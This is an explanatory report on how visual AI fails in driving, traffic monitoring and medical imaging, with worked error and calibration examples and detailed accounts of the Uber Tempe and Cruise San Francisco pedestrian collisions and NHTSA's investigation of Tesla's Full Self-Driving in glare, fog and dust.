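# Reliability of visual AI in driving, traffic monitoring and medical imaging

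## How a machine can be wrong about what it sees

Visual AI is software that turns pictures or readings from other sensors into something people can act on, such as a list of the objects around a car, a flag on a photograph of a driver, or an answer to a doctor's question about an X-ray. Carmakers build it into vehicles, road authorities use it to catch drivers holding phones, and hospitals use it to help read scans. It works well enough that people rely on it, so its mistakes can lead to an injury, a fine for the wrong person or a delayed treatment.

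A visual AI system may fail to detect something that is plainly there, or it may detect the thing and then act wrongly, as when a car detects a cyclist and pulls out anyway. It may also give an answer that does not depend on the image. Such answers are often correct, which makes the fault hard to catch.

### Perception systems

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of what is there. A car's sensors are cameras, often supplemented by radar, which measures distance and speed using radio waves, and sometimes by lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their position and speed, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path for the car, and control turns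 that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

When a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van, detection marks a region of the camera image as an object, and classification labels it "cyclist". Tracking links that region to the matching regions in earlier frames and calculates speed and direction from the change in position. Prediction extends the cyclist's path into the car's lane, and planning selects braking.

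*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software for autonomous vehicles, describes the usual design as a one-way cascade in which each step receives only the output of the step before it. If detection misses a cyclist, the planner can't avoid them. If classification labels the cyclist a signpost, the system will forecast their movement as if they were a signpost. If tracking fails to link one frame to the next, the system can't get the cyclist's speed from the camera. In all of these cases, the car would still hit the cyclist even if the planner were flawless. The planner can also make a bad choice when perception has given it a complete and correct description.

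A modular system leaves records between stages, such as boxes, labels and forecast paths, that investigators can use to tell a missed object from a bad decision. Newer "end-to-end" systems train the stages together, and perception may then exist only implicitly inside a large network, which makes the two failures harder to tell apart.

An empty list of objects is also ambiguous, because it can mean an empty road or a blinded camera. The planning software will treat the two the same way unless a separate check distinguishes them.

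### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, takes images and text together and answers in text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the template that most of these models share. A visual encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares, perhaps 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A connector translates those lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the translated squares in one sequence with the question. In the design that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes, it processes them exactly as if they were pieces of text.

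The image is therefore an extra input to a vision-language model, which can already produce text without one. If the squares are removed, the question is still valid input, and nothing in the basic design prevents the model from giving a fluent answer. A car's detector, by contrast, has no objects to report without a camera signal.

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question in words about a given image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open-ended form of the task and told their question writers to ask only questions that required the picture to answer. Even so, the answer could often be guessed from the wording. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, pointed out that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of that dataset's questions beginning "What sport is". "Yes" was right for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a",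 because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture and mostly asked about things that were in it.

A model's language prior is its tendency to favor certain answers based on the wording of the question alone. This is not a defect in itself, since radiologists also have expectations, and these usually help. It becomes a problem when the model answers from the prior and the user assumes the answer is based on the image.

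Visual grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit use the term slightly differently, to mean the ability to locate the part of an image that a piece of text refers to. The dependence is what matters for safety. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish grounding, which measures whether a model is right because of what the image shows, from accuracy, which measures only whether it is right. They also caution that when a model names the correct part of an image as its evidence, this doesn't show that it used that part.

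### Is the lung collapsed?

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray to a vision-language model and asks, "Is the lung collapsed?" A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it, and a good X-ray then shows the lung's edge as a thin line pulled away from the ribs. Suppose also that the answer to similarly worded questions in the model's training data was nearly always "no".

The model's output may be correct because it is based on the image. The line is there, the model outputs "yes", and it would have output "no" for a healthy X-ray.

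A model may answer correctly from the wording of the question alone, without using the image. Suppose it is asked whether a patient's lung has collapsed. The lung is healthy and the model answers "no", but it would have answered "no" to any X-ray. The answer does this patient no harm, and a test that counts correct answers will score it the same as one based on the X-ray. But the model will also answer "no" for a later patient whose lung has collapsed, and that patient will be harmed.

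A model may also be wrong when the image is clear. A radiologist would find the line on the X-ray within seconds, but the model answers "no". It may have misread the image, or its prior may have outweighed what the image shows. These errors need different fixes, since better training on X-rays will do little for a model that is not using them.

Finally, the model may be wrong because the image is poor or missing. The patient may have moved, the exposure may have been too dark, or the upload may have failed. No answer is then supported, and a useful reply would say that the question can't be answered from the image. If the model says the lung is intact and it is, the model is right only by luck. Some models even confidently describe an image that nobody supplied, an error researchers call a mirage.

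A single answer rarely shows which of these has happened. Testers can ask the question again without the image and measure how much accuracy remains (a no-image test), or they can change the image. Goyal and colleagues took the second approach in their dataset, which pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different correct answers. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong and cannot score above half.

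### Counting the errors

Suppose the model reads 1,000 chest X-rays, and that 50 of the patients do have a collapsed lung. The counts are invented.

| Model's answer | Lung collapsed | Lung not collapsed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Yes" | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| "No" | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes over, here 855 of 950, or 90%. If the developers lower the threshold for a "yes", sensitivity rises and specificity falls, because the model catches more collapsed lungs but also raises more false alarms. A doctor who has just received a "yes" will want to know the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which here is only 40 of 135, or about 30%.

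Overall accuracy is 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that answers "no" every time, without opening a single file, gets 95%.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a test: of all the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 0.3, 30% should turn out to be true. Suppose the model attaches 99% confidence to every "no" in the table and 90% to every "yes". Its "no" answers are right 98.8% of the time, close to the stated confidence, but its "yes" answers are right only 30% of the time. Researchers often summarise calibration in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the error is only about 8 percentage points, despite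 a gap of 60 points among the "yes" answers, because the "no" answers are far more numerous and their gap is small.

A program can be well calibrated without looking at the images. If "no" is the correct answer for 95% of patients, a program that always answers "no" with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a paper on medical vision-language models, therefore calls for confidence that reflects the individual patient's visual evidence as well as the correctness of the answer.

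Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the case to a person, when the evidence is missing or poor. It is useful only if the system declines the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the model declines the 60 darkest X-rays among the 865 that would have received a "no", and 6 of the 10 missed collapses are among them. The number of falsely reassured patients drops from 10 to 4, but a radiologist has to read the 60 X-rays. If the model declined 60 at random instead, it would avoid fewer than one of the misses on average.

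Recalibration alone may not be enough to screen out a model's wrong answers. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues explain in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) that the standard methods rescale a model's confidence but keep its order. A wrong answer with high confidence still ranks above a correct one with low confidence, so a rule that declines the least confident cases will discard the correct answer first.

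### What average accuracy leaves out

Some errors do more harm than others. If one missed collapse does as much harm as 100 false alarms, the model in the table causes 1,095 units of harm and the program that always answers "no" causes 5,000, even though the program has the higher accuracy. The right ratio is debatable and varies by field. In a car, a false alarm can also do harm, because braking hard for nothing risks a collision from behind.

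Errors also cluster in certain conditions. A detector might find 99.9% of pedestrians in clear weather and 90% in fog. If one pedestrian in a hundred appears in fog, its overall score is 99.8%, yet about half of its misses happen in fog. Misses also cluster in time. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, and whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as low sun, will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next twenty. If misses were random, a pedestrian missed in one frame would be detected in the next. Engineers combine sensors partly for this reason. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) merges detections from cameras, lidar and radar, but still lists limited visibility and sensor failure among the field's open challenges.

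An error may come with no warning. Two systems can be equally accurate while one assigns low confidence to most of its mistakes and the other assigns high confidence to all of them. A person supervising the first system has some idea when to step in, but the second system's mistakes look just like its correct answers.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much a perception error matters in a car depends on who is responsible for catching it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how person and machine divide the work.

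At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road, handles whatever the system does not, and takes over immediately when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) summarizes this for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set limits, and the people on board are passengers. If a part breaks or conditions move beyond those limits, the system must bring the vehicle to a stable stop without human help. SAE International calls this a "minimal risk condition".

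The levels describe roles and don't measure how well a system sees. A driver who stops watching at Level 2 still has the driver's role. SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses caused by a Level 2 feature's design limits, so a car could miss an obstacle without "failing" in this sense.

Each Level 2 or Level 4 system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of SAE International's examples covers only access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Another covers a military base in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. At Level 2, the driver judges whether the conditions suit the feature. A Level 4 system has to recognise for itself when it is leaving its domain. This partly involves judging how well it can detect its surroundings, because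 fog or a dirty lens can put a car outside its domain even on a road the system was designed for.

Abstaining is difficult in a moving car because the car must still do something when the system declines to judge what it sees. It can hand over to a driver, if it has one, or stop, but stopping in a live lane can be dangerous. A driverless vehicle may also ask for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the system while it continues to drive. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

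The time available to catch an error differs greatly between fields. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second. The driver of a car with a Level 2 system must respond at once. Even at Level 3, where the system drives but may ask a person to take over, SAE International requires it to keep driving for only "several seconds" after the request. In traffic monitoring, a reviewer can study the camera's photograph before anyone sends a fine. A clinic may have minutes in an emergency and weeks in routine screening, and a doctor who doubts an answer can repeat the X-ray or order another test. Byun and colleagues warn that a model that gives a wrong diagnosis with 90% confidence may lead the clinician to skip those tests.

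## Two pedestrian collisions, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane, then dragged her about 20 feet. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. Neither company still runs the programme involved. The investigations of both collisions are finished and give the sequence of events second by second, which makes it possible to separate the perception errors from the design choices that turned those errors into harm.

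Investigators reported no failed sensor in either car. Engineers have since written safety standards for failures of this kind, in which nothing breaks.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system did all the driving on a mapped route. An employee in the driver's seat, whom Uber called the vehicle operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

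Shortly before 10 p.m. on March 18, the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a road with street lights. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the median on the left, some distance from the nearest crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
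|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
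| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system registered her as an object for the whole 5.6 seconds, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict until the last moment that she would end up in front of the car.

The software predicted an object's path by combining its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, with a "goal" typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software treated it as new and ignored all of its earlier positions.

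A program cannot calculate an object's speed or direction from a single position. Suppose an object is 6 metres from the car's lane, then 5, then 4. A program with all three positions can predict that the object will soon enter the lane. If the label changes at the third reading and the program discards the first two, it can only predict that the object will stay 4 metres away. In Tempe, after every change of label except the last, the software went back to predicting that the woman would stand still. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up again, the software applied the lane-following goal and predicted that she would travel alongside the car.

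A person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and the NTSB accepted that object identification is difficult for any automated driving system. But software could have predicted this collision without classifying her correctly, because her successive positions formed a line across the road. Uber's design made the prediction depend on a stable classification, so errors in classifying her led to errors in predicting her path.

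The software also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still predict their path from their measured speed, but only if it had continually classified them as pedestrians, which it never did here. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators they routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained those operators on a closed course with motorised dummies.

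### The second before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned a path around the unknown object. At 1.2 seconds, it reclassified the object as a bicycle in the car's path, and steering around it was no longer possible. The system registered an emergency and, by design, withheld braking for one second.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so they programmed a one-second pause, which Uber called "action suppression", whenever a hazard required hard braking. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second and slowed only slightly, because of a right turn it had already planned.

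The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to reduce its force. Since the collision was now unavoidable, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause only partly explains the collision. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second of braking. At that rate the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Immediate braking within those limits would have lowered the impact speed without preventing the collision. During the preceding four seconds, wrong predictions had used up the time needed to prevent it.

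The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car was driving itself, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the collision on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

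### The operator

The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

The car's forward video shows less than the operator could have seen. The pedestrian appears in it only about two seconds before impact, as if out of complete darkness. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

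The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for relying so heavily on one person. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB cited research in which people became worse at catching an automated system's failures as those failures became rarer. A person who has completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, as this operator had, is in a poor position to notice a rare failure.

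### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had changed most of the design choices that mattered in the Tempe crash. The software kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, a second employee rode in the car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

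Uber simulated the collision using software from September 2018. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking in time to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own test on the one case it had studied most closely. By late 2019 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer.

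### San Francisco: a pedestrian in the wrong place

Cruise's car had nobody in the driver's seat. In January 2024 the company gave California's Public Utilities Commission two reports it had commissioned on the collision (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise redacted parts of Exponent's analysis but left the timeline readable.

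At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had stopped at a red light in adjacent lanes and then set off. A woman crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal cleared the robotaxi's lane, then paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her.

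Cruise's perception system detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the first impact. Within a second after that impact, classification and tracking became intermittent. The software still detected something ahead, and it sent steering and braking commands a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. The car's left front wheel ran over her.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A computer can respond faster, and the robotaxi's software had been predicting paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's, but did not account for what might happen if the two collided. Exponent listed this omission as a contributing factor. It also suggested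 that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been enough, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

### Why the car moved again

After any impact, the collision detection system in Cruise's software estimated where the car had been hit and how serious the collision was, then chose a response. Depending on the collision, the car would either stop and stay where it was or pull over so that it and everyone nearby weren't left exposed in a lane of traffic.

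The system used the object tracks from just before contact to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors had a view of only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it. The system therefore recorded a side impact and chose the milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane.

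The car braked to a halt 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, too briefly for a remote assistant to intervene, then drove forward with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. Exponent counted the map error as another contributing factor.

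The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the moment of impact until the car stopped. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it did not classify or track them, and the manoeuvre continued. The camera's picture was good enough, but the software made no effective use of it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver assistance concerns a different problem, which is cameras that can't get a clear picture because of glare, fog or dust.

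The software's fault monitoring triggered an immediate stop because the car's left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other wheels, not because the car had recognised a person. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.

Unstable classification, so harmful in Tempe, made no difference to this part of the San Francisco collision. Cruise's collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a possible person, so the response would have been the same whatever label she had. The software got her position wrong, and the harmful design choice was to make the car's movement after hitting someone depend on an unreliable estimate of where that person was. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, but if the software can't establish where an injured person is, any movement may run them over. Exponent observed that an alert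 human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What became of Cruise

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide. In November it recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes the defect to the collision detection system and warns that the failure could recur with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. According to Cruise, a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was on October 2.

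Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. In those meetings, staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but connection problems interfered and nobody pointed it out. The law firm did not find that Cruise intended to mislead anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Two of the company's crash reports to NHTSA had left out what happened after the impact. Cruise had already been penalized a separate $1.5 million for that omission, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.

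By January 2024 Cruise's chief executive had resigned, nine executives had lost their jobs and the company had laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). That December, General Motors announced in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and resources the work would need.

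NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that closed the case, counts five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and reports that the car took avoiding action in all five. The agency closed the case because the recall dealt with the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads. It made no finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough around pedestrians.

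General Motors has since turned to privately owned cars. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reported that the company plans by 2028 to sell a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The company has not ruled out a return to taxis. *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) quoted its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, as expecting privately owned cars and robotaxis to converge.

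## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver assistance system. Despite its name, it is only a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible for watching the road. It relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind. If the software doesn't detect this, the car may continue at full speed, and the driver may not know that anything is wrong.

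NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether FSD detects conditions such as glare, fog and dust and warns the driver in time. The agency has raised serious concerns but has not found a defect in the cars.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the four crashes that prompted the investigation. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged crashed after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone. NHTSA learned of the crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

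On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded this preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more technical stage. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators will also look at six more recent incidents that may be related.

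In 2024 NHTSA described the alleged problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In 2026 it narrowed this to a failure of degradation detection, which is a system's ability to recognize that its sensors can no longer see well enough. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

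Failing to warn the driver is a separate problem from failing to detect the vehicle. In thick fog, a camera may be unable to see a car 100 metres ahead, however good its software. But the software can still detect the fog, and a driver who gets a warning can slow down.

Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

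### Where the investigation stands

NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can proceed with a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters. The analysis can also end without a recall. It usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would end by September 2027. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, is often sharply critical of Tesla, and its headline makes a recall sound more certain than NHTSA has.

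On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due August 12. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about individual crashes, software changes and an internal document on radar. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to September 23.

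As of early December 2026, Tesla did not appear to have answered publicly, and NHTSA did not appear to have closed the case or sought a recall. Tesla may well have answered privately. In August 2025 it claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

### How degradation detection works

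NHTSA's July letter breaks degradation detection into intervals and asks Tesla how long each one lasts.

The system's time to respond starts when a condition comes into view, for example when the car rounds a bend and low sun shines into the front camera. The system then has to recognise the condition. It might do so from the image, if a large area has turned white or the contrast has collapsed, or from a drop in the confidence of its detections. This is difficult because the system may detect no objects either when the road is clear or when it can't see what is there. Fog can also thicken so gradually that no frame looks much worse than the one before.

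Once the system has recognised the condition, it decides whether to keep driving or disengage, and it alerts the driver. NHTSA asks for the time from recognition to decision, from recognition to alert, and from alert to disengagement. If the system disengages as it sounds the alert, the driver has no time to prepare. The agency therefore also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers before handing over, since slowing early gives the driver more time.

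At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres every second, so it travels about 58 metres further before a warning that arrives two seconds late. The table compares an alert one second after glare blinds the camera with an alert three seconds after. In both hypothetical cases, the glare begins when the car is six seconds, or 174 metres, from a stationary vehicle. The driver takes two seconds to respond to the alert, and the car holds its speed until the driver brakes. Hard braking then slows the car at 7 metres per second squared.

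| | Alert after 1 second | Alert after 3 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance left at the alert | 145 m | 87 m |
| Distance left when braking starts | 87 m | 29 m |
| Result | Stops 27 m short | Hits the vehicle at about 47 mph |

The example favours the system by assuming that the driver notices the alert at once. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road, as a Level 2 driver should be, could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers.

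Drivers can see fog for themselves, but they may still need the car to warn them, because they can't see directly how much the cameras' view has deteriorated. Glare in particular may ruin a camera's picture while the driver, behind a sun visor, still sees fairly well. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's statements to its customers could contribute to this. The July letter lists 15 public statements, most of them posts on X by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight. A footnote on Tesla's website does state that drivers must actively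 supervise the system.

### The price of a more sensitive warning

Tesla could make its system warn drivers earlier by lowering the threshold at which it treats a picture as degraded, but this would also cause more false alarms. Drivers who get a warning at every patch of shade will learn to ignore warnings, and needless braking is itself dangerous, as Uber's engineers recognised before the Tempe crash.

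NHTSA is trying to find out how Tesla balanced false alarms against missed cases. For two software components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it has asked for the threshold and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where the software correctly gave no alarm. It has also asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the change caused more misses. If Tesla reduced false braking by making the system slower to react to haze, some of the late warnings may be a side effect.

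The agency's findings on false braking are milder. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas on the day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This gives some reason to think that Tesla could accept a few more false alarms, but the hazard was low at the settings those cars had, and a much lower threshold could make it worse.

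### Cameras alone, or several sensors

Tesla removed the front radar from new cars in May 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of dropping radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also turned off the radar in older cars. Tesla introduced its degradation detection during the same transition.

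Musk argues that radar adds more error than information. In messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". The argument has some merit, because ordinary car radar measures distance and speed well but locates objects imprecisely, so it can confuse a bridge over the road with a car stopped on the road. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose between them.

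Adding a second sensor can make a car less safe if the car combines the two sensors' reports badly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles in glare, each raise a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches, and make their errors independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1% of obstacles, but false alarms rise to about 2%. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses 19% of obstacles, nearly twice as many as with the camera alone.

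But the software can rely on the camera in clear weather and on the radar in glare. Radar complements cameras well because sunlight does not affect it and radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does. It also gives the car a way to check its cameras, whereas a car with only cameras has to assess the quality of its pictures from the pictures themselves. If the radar is tracking a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing there, the mismatch is a sign that the camera may be unreliable.

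Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark and is generally less affected by glare than a camera is. But fog, smoke and dust scatter its laser pulses much as they scatter ordinary light, so a car with both cameras and lidar could still have trouble in thick fog.

In the same messages, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did, and Electrek now describes high-resolution radar as widely available. If so, Musk's stated reason for leaving radar out is weaker, and Tesla would need to defend the choice on other grounds, such as cost or how well cameras alone now perform.

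Tesla tries to reduce the effect of glare with a technique it calls direct photon counting. It uses the raw light readings from the camera's sensor, before the usual processing turns them into a picture for human eyes and loses detail in the brightest areas. In April 2025 Tesla told investors that this eliminated the degradation that glare causes. The technique could plausibly help a lot, as long as the light has not pushed the sensor past its maximum reading. It is much less promising for fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results, a list of the cars that can use the technique, and its view on whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

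During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency believes it bears on Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, tests and data behind it. Electrek thinks it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects what cameras miss. The document is not public, so this is a guess from the title. It might report a test in which radar prevented crashes, or it might be a proposal that other engineers rejected for good reasons.

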